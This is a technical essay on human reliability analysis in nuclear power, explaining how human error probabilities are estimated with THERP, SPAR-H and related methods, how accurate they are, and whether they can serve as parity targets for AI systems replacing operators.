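# Human error probabilities as reliability targets for AI systems

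## What a human error probability is and why it is proposed as a target for AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people might make in a technical system and estimating how likely those errors are. It developed through work on nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and its best-known estimates are for people who run and maintain power plants. Its basic unit is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person makes a given error when performing a given task. As AI systems are considered for some of those tasks, the HEP looks like a ready-made standard for them. If a trained operator fails once in a thousand attempts, an AI system that fails less often would seem fit to take over.

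Restoring a valve after maintenance is a typical task of this kind. Suppose a technician closes a valve on the pipe that carries emergency cooling water to a reactor's steam generators, so that colleagues can service a pump. Someone has to reopen it afterwards. If nobody does, nothing happens at first, because the plant doesn't use the emergency water in normal operation. The valve stays shut until a test or inspection reveals the mistake, or until an emergency occurs and no water comes. Something close to this happened at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes how an unexplained maintenance tagout (workers disable a piece of equipment and hang a warning tag on it) had cut off the emergency feedwater, which deprived the steam generators of cooling water.

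To put a number on such an error, one counts. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define the HEP as

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{number of errors of a given type}}{\text{number of opportunities for that error}}$$

If technicians had to restore valves like this one 20,000 times and left the valve shut 20 times (the numbers are invented), the HEP would be 0.001. The denominator is the number of occasions, not hours. Swain and Guttmann dropped their earlier term, "human error rate", because some readers assumed that a rate must be per unit of time. They also apply the term HEP to any estimate of the probability, including one based on an analyst's judgment, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone whether an estimate is based on counted errors.

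An "error" here is an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate. The term does not imply blame or damage. Leaving the valve shut is an error of omission, and operating it wrongly is an error of commission. Swain and Guttmann separately list unwanted extra acts, steps done out of order and steps done at the wrong time. In one of their examples, an operator spills coffee on the floor, which counts as an error because the coffee could have hit the control panel. An HEP therefore measures how often people make errors, most of which harm nobody.

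### How the figures enter a risk assessment

Engineers want HEPs mainly as inputs to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors into the probability of an accident. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), list three questions behind any risk assessment: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Part of the model usually consists of fault trees, diagrams that break a failure such as "no emergency water" into the smaller failures that would cause it. Some of these are mechanical and others are human errors. The HRA analyst identifies the possible human errors, fits them into the model, and quantifies them.

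To estimate the chance that the valve is shut when the water is needed, the analyst combines the HEP for restoring it with how often maintenance takes place and how long a shut valve goes unnoticed. Suppose that this chance is 1 in 1,000 and that the pump fails to start 2 times in 1,000. Either failure stops the water, so the water fails to arrive about 3 times in 1,000, and a third of that risk comes from human error. In real plants the human share can be larger, so a risk model that left people out would miss much of what goes wrong. Forester and colleagues report industry data in which 51% of 180 "significant" nuclear events in 1983 and 1984 were attributed to human performance problems of some kind.

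The calculation also uses three other terms. A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as stress, training, time pressure or display design, that raises or lowers an HEP. Recovery means detecting and correcting an error before it does harm. Dependence is how much one failure makes another more likely. For example, a technician who has miscalibrated one gauge may be more likely to miscalibrate the next.

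This tradition gives considerable weight to performance shaping factors. Swain and Guttmann hold that most errors in a well-organized workplace come from the situation, such as badly written procedures, confusable labels, poor equipment design and management practices. When maintenance staff skip a written procedure, Swain and Guttmann want to know why before anyone blames the staff, and they report that the procedure is nearly always inconvenient to use. On this view, an HEP describes a person working at a particular panel with a particular set of instructions, so a standard for machines based on that HEP also depends on those conditions.

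### From weapons to reactors

Kelly and Boring date the first HRA to the 1950s, when Sandia, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. The method got its name in the early 1960s. Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in five steps. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists the human operations related to it, predicts an error rate for each, works out how the errors affect the system, and recommends changes. The analyst then repeats the steps with the changes in place until the damage from human error falls to an acceptable level. Swain drew on a new data bank from the American Institute for Research, but much still depended on judgment, and he called predicting error an art as well as a science.

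Nuclear power adopted the method with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which assessed accident risks at US commercial plants. The study printed only summaries of the work by its human reliability analysts, Swain and Guttmann. Readers had trouble seeing where the error probabilities came from, and this was one reason Swain and Guttmann wrote a handbook. The draft came out in October 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. The final version, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in August 1983. Values near one in a thousand are common for routine actions in its tables, which remain the obvious place to look for a human error probability.

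The handbook was thoroughly vetted for its day. It drew on over 300 sources, according to *Research Information Letter No. 140*, the 1984 memorandum with which Minogue, the NRC's research director, sent the handbook to the agency's reactor regulators. In one exercise, 29 specialists worked through plant problems with the draft, and at least 20 US risk assessments used it as a reference before the final text appeared. Even so, Minogue called the state of the art "barely beyond its infancy" and warned users against unwarranted assumptions about how precisely anyone could estimate an HEP.

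Later methods were mostly designed to account for operators' thinking in more detail. Forester and colleagues point out that operators at both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl took actions that seemed reasonable given their mistaken beliefs about the plant. A table of slips in reading dials and turning switches is little help with that kind of failure. Kelly and Boring's timeline of methods includes HEART (1986), ASEP (1987, a simplified THERP), ATHEANA (1996), CREAM (1998) and SPAR-H (2005). Analysts using ATHEANA, for instance, look for combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make operators likely to fail. In the NRC's more recent IDHEAS-ECA method, they divide a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and consider how each could fail. Analysts using these methods still end by estimating an HEP.

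### Prediction, improvement and the missing threshold

The handbook's stated purposes were to help analysts assess human errors that could disable a plant's safety systems, and find error-prone equipment, procedures and practices so that these could be improved. Swain and Guttmann made only modest claims for its numbers, which they thought adequate for comparing the merits of equipment layouts, procedures and operating practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants".

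Neither purpose requires a view on what error rate is acceptable, and no step in the method produces one. Swain tells the analyst to repeat the five steps until the system's degradation is acceptable, but the acceptable level has to come from whoever decides what the system must achieve. In this tradition, a high HEP is a reason to relabel the valves or rewrite the checklist. If the relabelling works, the HEP falls, and any AI target copied from it should immediately become stricter. It would be odd for a safety requirement to change for that reason, and the problem comes from treating a measurement of current practice as a requirement.

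A second reason a tabulated HEP cannot double as a tolerance is that whether one in a thousand is acceptable depends on the safeguards against the error. That rate may matter little for a valve that has a reliable position indicator and a flow test after every job, but it may dominate the risk for a valve that nobody checks until an emergency. Plants can tolerate human errors at such rates because they do not rely on any single action. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), describes this principle as multiple independent layers of defence, with no single layer exclusively relied on.

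### Why the figures appeal to people setting AI targets

A parity target requires an AI system's error rate to be no higher than that of the people it replaces. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, observe that AI builders often treat matching or exceeding human performance as the "gold standard", and that people informally quote human performance at 95% for a given task. They suspect that this figure comes from tests such as image recognition, and they doubt that it is a realistic measure of people, who often notice and correct their mistakes. Such a loose figure is not a useful target for the system they consider, a robotic glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive waste), where a robot that grasps a sharp object badly can breach containment.

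HEPs are a clear improvement on that. They are numbers, so a test can show whether a system meets them. They are also specific to tasks, with separate values for reading a display, operating a switch and checking a colleague's work. Finally, they have strong practical appeal because they describe the status quo. The plant already runs with people who err at about this rate, and its regulator has licensed it on that basis. Requiring a lower error rate from an AI system could mean keeping people in the job who err more often than the system would.

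*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study commissioned to advise Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, comes close to proposing HEPs as targets for AI. It discusses the British principle that plants should depend as little as possible on human action to stay safe, and considers three options: putting a machine-learning system in sole charge, using the same system with a human as backup, and keeping the human because nobody can show that the machine is equivalent or better. The study suggests that if a safety case already contains an assumption about human performance, the assumption could carry over to the machine "as a benchmark of improvement". It doesn't name a particular table of HEPs, but in a nuclear safety case such an assumption would normally be an HEP.

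Human error probabilities are also attractive as targets because the usual ways of assessing reliability are hard to apply to AI. Engineers can draw on failure records for similar pumps when assessing a pump, but the three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify an AI component's probability of failure within a system. Developers can run the component many times and count its errors, but the count alone does not show whether the component is good enough. A human error probability for the same task gives them a standard to compare it with.

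A human error probability (HEP) may be too lenient a target for AI. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writing from the Halden research project in Norway, contrasts AI engineers who speak of correct answers 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where the required failure rates are around one in a million. A system that erred once in a thousand times would have an error rate sixty times lower than one that was right 94% of the time, and would match many tabulated HEPs, but its error rate would still be a thousand times higher than Bye's figure. The two standards need not conflict, since one in a thousand can describe a single action and one in a million the whole arrangement of actions, alarms and automatic protection around it. But an AI system that takes over the action also takes over its role in that arrangement, which the HEP alone does not specify.

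### The replacement argument

The short argument for parity is that if a person errs once in a thousand times and a machine errs no more often, the machine can take over the task. That conclusion requires seven premises.

1. The human figure is accurate enough. If the tabulated HEP is higher than the technicians' real error probability, a machine can meet it and still do worse than they do.
2. The figure describes the same task that the AI system will do. An HEP for reopening one valve from a written list may not cover working out which valves ought to be open.
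3. The AI system's measured error rate on the task is no higher than the figure.
4. People and equipment will catch the system's errors as often as they caught the person's.
5. The system's errors will not cluster more than the person's did. A forgetful technician leaves a valve shut at one plant, whereas copies of one program could do so at every plant that runs it.
6. The AI system brings no kind of failure that the figure omits. Swain and Guttmann, for example, excluded malevolent behaviour and dealt only with people who mean to do the right thing.
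7. Being no worse than a person is good enough.

The conclusion is that the AI system is reliable enough to replace the human operator.

An ordinary performance test provides evidence only about the third premise. A PRA estimates recovery and dependence separately from the HEP, and replacing the operator can change all three. Suppose that a technician errs once in a thousand jobs and a checker misses one error in ten, so that one job in 10,000 ends with the valve shut. A machine then replaces the technician and errs half as often, but its errors look so plausible that the checker misses four in ten. Two jobs in 10,000 now end with the valve shut, so the plant is less safe even though the machine makes fewer errors than the technician did.

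The first six premises together support the claim that replacing the person with the machine leaves the plant no more dangerous than before. Evidence can count for or against each of them. The seventh premise is that the replacement is therefore permissible. Error counts cannot settle this, because it concerns what the people exposed to the risk are entitled to expect. If any premise fails, the machine may still be far better than the person, but meeting the parity target no longer justifies trusting it with the valve, and the plant's owner needs some other reason to do so.

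## How the methods assign an error rate to a task

Analysts seldom have a count of errors for the task they are assessing. Nobody records how often technicians restore one particular valve, and a crew's response to a burst coolant pipe, which may matter far more to the risk, is too rare to count. The THERP method therefore splits a task into ordinary actions for which there is data, or at least informed opinion, such as reading a meter, skipping a line in a procedure, or reaching for the wrong switch. The analyst looks up a probability for each action, adjusts it for the circumstances, and combines the results into an estimate for the whole task.

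*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) works through the method with hypothetical examples, taking its probabilities from the final edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook.

### Listing the possible errors

The analyst first tours the control room and has an operator talk through the job until the analyst could do it too. The analyst also has to learn how the plant uses its terms, because this affects what a task includes. At the plant in Bell and Swain's main example, to "verify" a valve means to check its position and correct it if it is wrong.

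The next step is the task analysis, a table with a row for each action. Each row gives the equipment, what the operator must do, where the controls are, which display confirms the result, and which errors are likely. In the example, the reactor is losing coolant through a small leak and an operator has to throttle four valves with four switches. Bell and Swain list two errors. The operator might forget the valves altogether, or might use a similar switch right beside the fourth one, at the end of the row. They rule out choosing the wrong group of switches because coloured tape marks off the right group on the panel.

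Analysts seldom work out what operating the wrong switch would do, or what else an operator might touch that the procedure doesn't mention. The resulting human error probability (HEP) covers errors in assigned actions. An AI system with access to every control could take many unassigned actions, and the HEP offers little to compare them with.

### Drawing the event tree

The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that forks at each action into a correct branch and an incorrect one. Bell and Swain use one to estimate how often an operator leaves an emergency diesel generator unable to start. Once a month, an operator runs the generator for two hours. The procedure then requires the operator to verify that it is set to start automatically. If the operator forgets and leaves it in manual mode, it will not start when the plant loses power.

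The operator can forget in three ways.

- The operator ignores the written procedure (probability 0.05) and then forgets the step (0.05).
- The operator uses the procedure (0.95) but does not use its checkoff boxes properly (0.5), and omits the step (0.01).
- The operator uses both the procedure and the checkoff boxes properly (0.95 × 0.5), and omits the step all the same (0.003).

Multiplying along each path and adding the paths gives the probability of failure:

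$$0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.003 \approx 0.009$$

So about 9 tests in 1,000 leave a generator that will not start by itself. The listed value for "omits a step, with a checklist" is 0.003, a third of that rate. It applies to an operator who follows the rules, whereas 0.009 reflects how Bell and Swain expect operators to behave. If an AI system is to take over the test, 0.009 is the better estimate of the plant's current error rate.

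The result also depends heavily on how the plant is managed. Bell and Swain use 0.5 for careless checkoff only because they have no information about this plant, and they would choose a lower number where supervision was excellent. If every operator used the checklist properly, the result would fall to 0.003, even if their memory were no better.

### Looking up the nominal values

Each number on the tree starts as a nominal HEP, the tabulated probability of error for a type of action before any adjustment. The handbook has 27 tables, and the values below all come from the 1983 edition, as Bell and Swain quote them.

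| Error | Nominal HEP | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting a step from a list of more than ten, using checkoff properly | 0.003 | 3 |
| Omitting a step from such a list without proper checkoff | 0.01 | 3 |
| Omitting a step when working without the written procedure | 0.05 | 5 |
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 | 3 |
| Misreading a meter with a pointer | 0.003 | 3 |
| Choosing the wrong control from a clearly grouped set | 0.001 | 3 |
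| Choosing the wrong control among lookalikes that only labels tell apart | 0.003 | 3 |
| Failing to respond to one of ten alarms that sound together | 0.05 | 5 |

Much of the variation in error rates comes from the equipment. The same operator has a 0.001 probability of misreading a digital display, 0.003 for a pointer, and 0.006 for a chart recorder, which plots readings on paper.

Bell and Swain explain that a nominal value also applies only under certain conditions, unless the handbook states otherwise. The plant is running normally, and the staff are qualified, have at least six months in the job and wear no protective clothing. Management controls are about average for the industry, and the control room is adequately lit, quiet and comfortable. The analyst has to change the value if the conditions differ.

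### What the error factor means

The error factor expresses the uncertainty around an HEP as the ratio of the 95th percentile of its uncertainty distribution to the median. Kelly and Boring's NRC course gives the example of a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 5. Multiplying the median by 5 gives an upper bound of 0.005, and dividing by 5 gives a lower bound of 0.0002. These bounds contain 90% of the distribution.

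The calculation assumes a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the HEP follows the familiar bell curve. On the ordinary scale the distribution has a long tail of high values, and these pull the mean above the median. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 5}{1.645} \approx 0.978$$

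and the mean is

$$0.001 \times e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 0.0016$$

With an error factor of 10, the mean would be about 2.7 times the median.

The handbook tabulates HEPs as medians, but analysts convert them to means before putting them into a PRA. If the same human action has a median HEP of 0.001 and a mean of 0.0016, an AI system that erred 13 times in 10,000 would miss a target set at the median but meet one set at the mean. The mean is the more natural target if the question is whether the plant's estimated risk goes up, because the risk model already uses it.

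Bell and Swain say that the range approximates the spread of HEPs across all the situations in which people perform the action, and that its width comes from judgment, not statistics. In Kelly and Boring's example, operators in one setting may err 2 times in 10,000 and operators in a different setting 50 times in 10,000. A machine that erred 10 times in 10,000 would make five times as many errors as the operators in the first setting and a fifth as many as those in the second.

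### Adjusting for the situation

The analyst adapts a nominal HEP by multiplying it by factors for the conditions that shape performance. Kelly and Boring list THERP multipliers of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10 for combinations of stress, type of task and experience. For experienced staff under moderately high stress, Bell and Swain double the HEP of a step-by-step action, such as turning a switch, and multiply the HEP of a dynamic task by five. In the handbook, a dynamic task is one in which the operator has to follow several readings over time or make decisions.

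In the coolant leak, the operator must keep reading the reactor's pressure from a chart recorder. The nominal HEP for this task is 0.006, but it rises to 0.03 because monitoring under stress is a dynamic task. Bell and Swain judge that a second operator in the room would notice about half of such mistakes, which leaves a probability of about 0.015 that an error occurs and goes uncorrected.

Meanwhile a colleague goes to close valves elsewhere in the plant. The nominal HEP for forgetting one of those tasks is 0.01. Bell and Swain double it for stress and double it again because the operator is wearing hot, uncomfortable protective clothing, which gives 0.04. They admit that some analysts might find the second doubling too pessimistic. Two careful analysts could reasonably choose 0.02 and 0.04, and a parity target would depend on which estimate was used.

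Stress and protective clothing make people less reliable but don't affect a program. A target that includes these multipliers fairly represents how reliable a person would be at the plant, but it also allows the highest error rate in an emergency, when an error is likely to do the most harm.

### Combining the actions

The last step is to combine the probabilities for the actions into one for the whole task, which the NRC course does with a fault tree. In its example, operators have to isolate the reactor's coolant system from another system that removes leftover heat after shutdown. They must restore signal power, restore power to the control circuits, and close at least one of two valves. Kelly and Boring give the two power steps an HEP of 0.01 each. They give the first valve 0.01 and the second 0.5, since an operator who has missed one valve may well miss the other.

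Failure at either power step defeats the task, so the analyst adds those probabilities. The valves defeat it only if both stay open, so the analyst multiplies theirs:

$$0.01 + 0.01 + (0.01 \times 0.5) = 0.025$$

Ordinary steps, each with a starting HEP of one in a hundred, add up to a task that fails about one time in forty. Adding the probabilities gives a good approximation when they are small. The exact answer here is 0.0248.

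Longer tasks are more likely to fail. For the coolant leak, Bell and Swain count nine control-room errors that could each make the response fail, and the chance that the crew makes at least one is about 0.08. With the same crew, an alarm that reminds the operator of a falling water level lowers this to 0.073, and replacing the chart recorder with a digital display and redrawing a graph the operator has to consult would lower it to 0.042.

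Poor design can also add errors to the list. Bell and Swain analyse a monthly pump test twice. With well-marked, well-placed controls, they find three ways to leave the pump unavailable afterwards, each with a probability of 0.003, and the test goes wrong about 1 time in 100. They then assume that the switches are scattered among lookalikes and that a valve sticks and has an unclear label, which brings the number of ways to fail to ten. None has a nominal HEP above 0.005, but the test now goes wrong about 3 times in 100.

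A target therefore has to say whether it applies to an action or to a task. Kelly and Boring warn that analysts often misapply THERP by choosing one value for a whole task without breaking it down. The same slip is open to people who set targets for AI. Suppose that a developer learns that operators fail at the isolation task one time in forty, and accepts a system that fails at each *step* one time in forty. If the second valve still has a probability of 0.5, the system will fail at the task about one time in sixteen:

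$$0.025 + 0.025 + (0.025 \times 0.5) = 0.0625$$

The opposite mistake is to apply the one-in-a-hundred figure for a single step to the whole task. This would mean rejecting a system that fails at the task one time in fifty, even though the operators fail more often.

### Other ways to reach a number

THERP takes a lot of work, and later methods mostly reduce that work or account better for human thinking. Kelly and Boring distinguish between methods that match the whole task to a description and methods that calculate an HEP from the factors that affect performance.

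A HEART analyst chooses, from a set of generic tasks, the one that most resembles the job, then multiplies that task's error probability to allow for unfavourable conditions. Kelly and Boring call both HEART and THERP hybrids because each starts from a match and then adjusts it. A HEART analyst can match a whole job at once, where a THERP analyst would look up a probability for every switch. Matching the whole job is quicker, but the estimate then rests on one judgment of resemblance.

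SPAR-H, which the NRC uses to analyse events at plants, has only two starting values: a nominal HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis, such as working out whether a pump should be running, and 0.001 for action, such as restarting it. The analyst rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. For instance, extreme stress multiplies either starting value by five, to 0.05 for diagnosis and 0.005 for action, and missing procedures multiply either value by fifty.

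Multiplying several bad ratings together could produce a probability above 1. When three or more factors are worse than nominal, the analyst therefore uses a correction, in which *N* is the nominal HEP and *M* is the product of all the multipliers:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N \times M}{N \times (M - 1) + 1}$$

In Kelly and Boring's example, a crew is trying to restore service water, a cooling supply, after it has failed. The crew has barely enough time (a multiplier of 10), high stress (2) and a highly complex job (5), so *M* is 100 and the HEP for the action is 0.091, which the course rounds to 0.1. Kelly and Boring leave out diagnosis because they assume the crew can easily see what is wrong. The table below includes diagnosis and adds two easier versions of the same job.

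| | Good conditions | Nominal conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | plenty (× 0.1) | enough (× 1) | barely enough (× 10) |
| Stress | nominal (× 1) | nominal (× 1) | high (× 2) |
| Complexity | nominal (× 1) | nominal (× 1) | high (× 5) |
| Training | high (× 0.5) | nominal (× 1) | nominal (× 1) |
| Displays and controls | good (× 0.5) | nominal (× 1) | nominal (× 1) |
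| HEP for diagnosis | 0.00025 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| HEP for action | 0.000025 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| Diagnosis and action together | about 0.0003 | 0.011 | 0.59 |

The HEP for the action alone is more than 3,000 times higher in the bad conditions than in the good ones. With diagnosis included, the crew would fail more than half the time in bad conditions. The parity rule, which also gives the target of one in a thousand, would then allow an AI system to fail that often, and few people would accept that. In good conditions, the same rule would require a system that fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000, and a developer would need a very large number of trials to show that.

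An HEP of 0.001 also means something slightly different in SPAR-H than in THERP, because SPAR-H analysts treat the HEP as a mean and the THERP handbook gives medians.

The NRC's IDHEAS methods model the operator's thinking in the most detail. Analysts using IDHEAS-ECA separately estimate the probability that each cognitive function, such as detection or decision-making, will fail. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a related method for control-room crews responding to a disturbance while the plant is at power. It defines ways a crew can fail, such as missing a key alarm, dismissing critical data, stopping the search for data too early, or choosing an inappropriate strategy.

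Each of the 15 kinds of failure has its own decision tree. The analyst answers questions about the situation and follows the matching path to an HEP, which a panel of experts estimated. The analyst then combines the HEPs for every failure that could defeat the response, and separately assesses whether the crew has enough time. One aim of the method was to reduce differences between analysts' results for the same event.

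For a comparison with AI, the list of failures may be more useful than the final number. A developer could test whether a system dismisses correct readings or settles on an explanation too soon, and compare it with the crew on each point. But the figures apply to a trained crew working together, so an AI system that replaces one member needs a different benchmark, which the method does not provide.

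### Where one in a thousand comes from

SPAR-H assigns an action a nominal error probability of 0.001, and the THERP handbook gives the same value for reading a digital display or choosing from well-grouped controls. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because SPAR-H's developers derived its probabilities from THERP. Bell and Swain remark that most HEPs for nuclear plant tasks are of this order, which they consider very low compared with other industries.

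Sometimes the figure is little more than a placeholder. In the coolant-leak example, 13 of the 27 control-room errors have a nominal HEP of 0.001. For six of those, the handbook suggests a smaller value, either 0.0001 or negligible, but Bell and Swain use 0.001 to keep the example from becoming too simple. In another exercise, a technician under time pressure adjusts three amplifiers, a task whose HEP is usually negligible. Bell and Swain assign 0.001 to each adjustment because they feel that stress can disrupt even easy, well-practised work, though they call the value "somewhat arbitrary".

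Kelly and Boring give broader ranges for human performance as a whole.

| Performance | Typical HEP |
|---|---|
| Exceptionally good | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Average or nominal | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Poor | 1 in 10, up to failure every time |

An error rate of one in a thousand is thus at the favourable end of normal human performance. It applies to a single routine action by an experienced person who has time, clear labels and a good procedure. Kelly and Boring add that people are much less reliable than typical hardware, and that regulators who want lower HEPs are being unrealistic. A target of parity with humans is therefore less strict for an AI system than the targets engineers usually set for equipment.

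SPAR-H's nominal error probability for diagnosis is ten times its value for action, before any multiplier for conditions such as stress. THERP uses a separate model for diagnosis, in which the probability that the control-room crew has not yet diagnosed the problem falls with time after the first clear signal. Because there is no single human error rate for diagnosis, a target based on human performance would have to specify how many minutes the crew has had since that signal.

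Some HEPs in a risk assessment are deliberately high screening values rather than best estimates. To save effort, analysts often start with a value such as 0.5 and study the error in detail only if it matters to the plant's risk. Under the good practices that Kelly and Boring teach, screening values for actions after an accident has begun must be at least 0.1. If the error proves unimportant, the screening value can stay in the model. If a plant then used that value as a benchmark for a machine, the machine could meet it and still be far less reliable than the operator.

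## How accurate the human figures are and what that means for a test against them

The first premise of the replacement argument is that the human figure is accurate enough. How accurate it has to be depends on its use. An analyst ranking a plant's human errors by importance can often use an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three, because the errors differ in importance by much more than that. A parity target needs a more accurate estimate, because the difference between human and machine may be small. If a plant replaces its operators because they err 10 times in 10,000 and a machine errs 8 times, it is acting on a difference of one fifth.

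### Where the numbers came from

In the 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, Swain and Guttmann list the sources of their figures as nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, industrial and military data, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. They describe the human error probabilities as "derived from related performance measures and experience". A figure for a reactor operator may therefore come from people who did a similar task elsewhere, adjusted as Swain and Guttmann thought reasonable.

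The draft handbook titles the part that covers the data "An Interim Human Performance Data Bank", and its closing chapter has one section on the handbook's limitations and another on the research needed to improve the estimates. The handbook presents its numbers as adequate for "gross" comparisons between plants. Deciding whether a machine errs slightly less often than an operator requires a much finer comparison.

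Many of the HEPs in risk assessments were best estimates from subjective expert judgment, so Voska and O'Brien (1984), in *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports*, wanted to use plant reports to find better numbers. American plants had to report certain unsafe or potentially unsafe events to the NRC, which held more than 30,000 such reports by 1984. In earlier work that Voska and O'Brien describe, analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory read over 11,800 report summaries and found 1,113 human errors connected with pumps, valves and electrical equipment. Some of the errors were easy to miss. For example, one report listed a mechanical fault as the cause of a pump's failure, although the pump would have worked if the operators had set its valves correctly.

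The reports record only what went wrong, so analysts also have to estimate how often the same action went right. A group at Iowa State University avoided this problem by dividing operator errors by hours of operation, but errors per hour are of little use in a risk model. The error count is also doubtful. An operator who notices a slip and corrects it at once may have nothing to report, and staff who expect punishment have a reason not to report their errors. Both effects make the HEP too low if it is meant to cover every error, including those that people catch.

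A dissertation published by GRS, Germany's reactor safety organisation, still described the data for evaluating human reliability as incomplete and inadequately validated.

### Tests against counted errors

One way to check a method is to give analysts tasks whose error rates are already known and see how close their estimates come. Barry Kirwan, a British human reliability specialist, did this in the 1990s for THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quick method from the British nuclear industry. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that he took 30 tasks from CORE-DATA, a database of human errors. For all but one task, the error rate came from observation in plants or simulators. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the rates.

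On average, 72% of an analyst's estimates fell within a factor of 10 of the observed rate, and no analyst had fewer than 60% in that range. Nearly 77% of the analysts produced estimates that correlated significantly with the observed rates. Errors tended to be on the cautious side with JHEDI, less so with HEART and least with THERP. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Bell and Holroyd (2009) conclude from Kirwan's work that all three methods were reasonably accurate and that none outperformed the others.

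"Reasonably accurate" estimates can still be far from the truth. If 72% of them are within a factor of 10 of the true value, 90% are within a factor of about 33, assuming that they are too high as often as too low and that the logarithm of their error follows a bell curve. The handbook's error factors, which are also meant to cover 90% of cases, are only 3 or 5 for most routine actions. The comparison is a little unfair to the handbook because Kirwan's analysts also had to choose, adjust and combine the values, but a target taken from a real risk assessment has been through the same steps.

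The analysts also could not tell which of their estimates to trust. Their confidence matched their accuracy only 23% of the time, and they were overconfident about as often as underconfident. The tasks resembled maintenance more than emergency response, and Kirwan left out work that required operators to reason from their knowledge of the plant. His results are therefore better evidence about maintenance tasks, such as reopening a valve, than about diagnosing an accident.

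Two smaller tests outside nuclear power gave broadly similar results. Maguire used HEART to estimate aircrew error rates in tasks such as landing and hovering, and came within a factor of 10 of rates derived from US Army accident records. Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory and counted an error when they failed to shut down a machine in time for maintenance. The observed error rate was 0.029. Zimolong's THERP estimate was 0.016 or 0.024, depending on which multiplier he chose. A second method, SLIM, which turns judges' ratings of performance shaping factors into a probability, gave 0.037.

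Those estimates are close, but they are averages over twelve sets of working conditions. When judges ranked the twelve by difficulty, their ranking correlated only weakly with the participants' results (0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement). They expected workload to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information mattered more. The test has weaknesses, because the judges had no expertise in HRA and some participants may have deliberately delayed maintenance to finish more parts. The result still matters for AI targets, because a plant might give a machine only the easy jobs or only the hard ones, and an estimate that is right on average could be wrong for those jobs.

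### Operators' simulator examinations

The largest count of nuclear operators' errors among these studies comes from requalification examinations for licensed operators in the United States. In part of the examination, operators handled simulated faults while an examiner watched. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues (1995), in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, collected 4,071 critical tasks from the examiners' reports. The operators failed 45 of them, or 1.1%.

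Gore and colleagues had planned to work out a failure rate for each type of task, but 45 failures were too few to divide among the many types. Instead, four licensing examiners applied ASEP, the simplified version of THERP, to a random sample of 162 tasks and to all 45 failures. On average, the estimates were about twice the observed failure rate. Small estimates had little or no bias, but larger ones were considerably too high.

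Swain intended ASEP to be somewhat pessimistic, to allow for errors an analyst might overlook. This is a sensible precaution in a risk assessment, where an overestimate mostly leads to extra safety work. But an AI system that exactly matched the average ASEP estimate would fail these tasks about twice as often as the operators did.

The examinations are limited as evidence. They tested individuals, whereas a risk assessment often needs the probability that a whole crew fails. The examiners had little information about each plant's design and filled the gaps from experience. Gore and colleagues also draw no conclusion about how operators would perform in a real accident.

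### Crews in simulated emergencies

To test predictions for emergencies, researchers need crews and a simulator. In the largest effort of this kind, at Halden in Norway, 14 crews of real operators went through simulated accidents while analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail. Organisations from ten countries took part. The final report, the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), assesses 14 applications of HRA methods, including THERP, HEART and SPAR-H in various forms.

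*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes the two kinds of accident, each with an easy and a hard version, and compares the predictions with the results. In the first, a tube bursts in a steam generator and reactor coolant leaks through it. In the second, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew cannot restore it, they have to cool the reactor directly by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. Under the procedure, they start doing this when the level in two of the three steam generators falls below 12%. In the hard version, two of the level gauges stick above 12% while the generators boil dry, so a crew that waits for the written condition will never start.

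Even without the highest and lowest, the analysts' predictions for the same event differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the loss of water. The spread may have narrowed partly through practice, because the analysts predicted the loss of water after discussing the crews' results for the burst tube. No method was consistently the most cautious or the most optimistic, so a plant could not correct for the disagreement by dividing one method's estimates by a fixed number.

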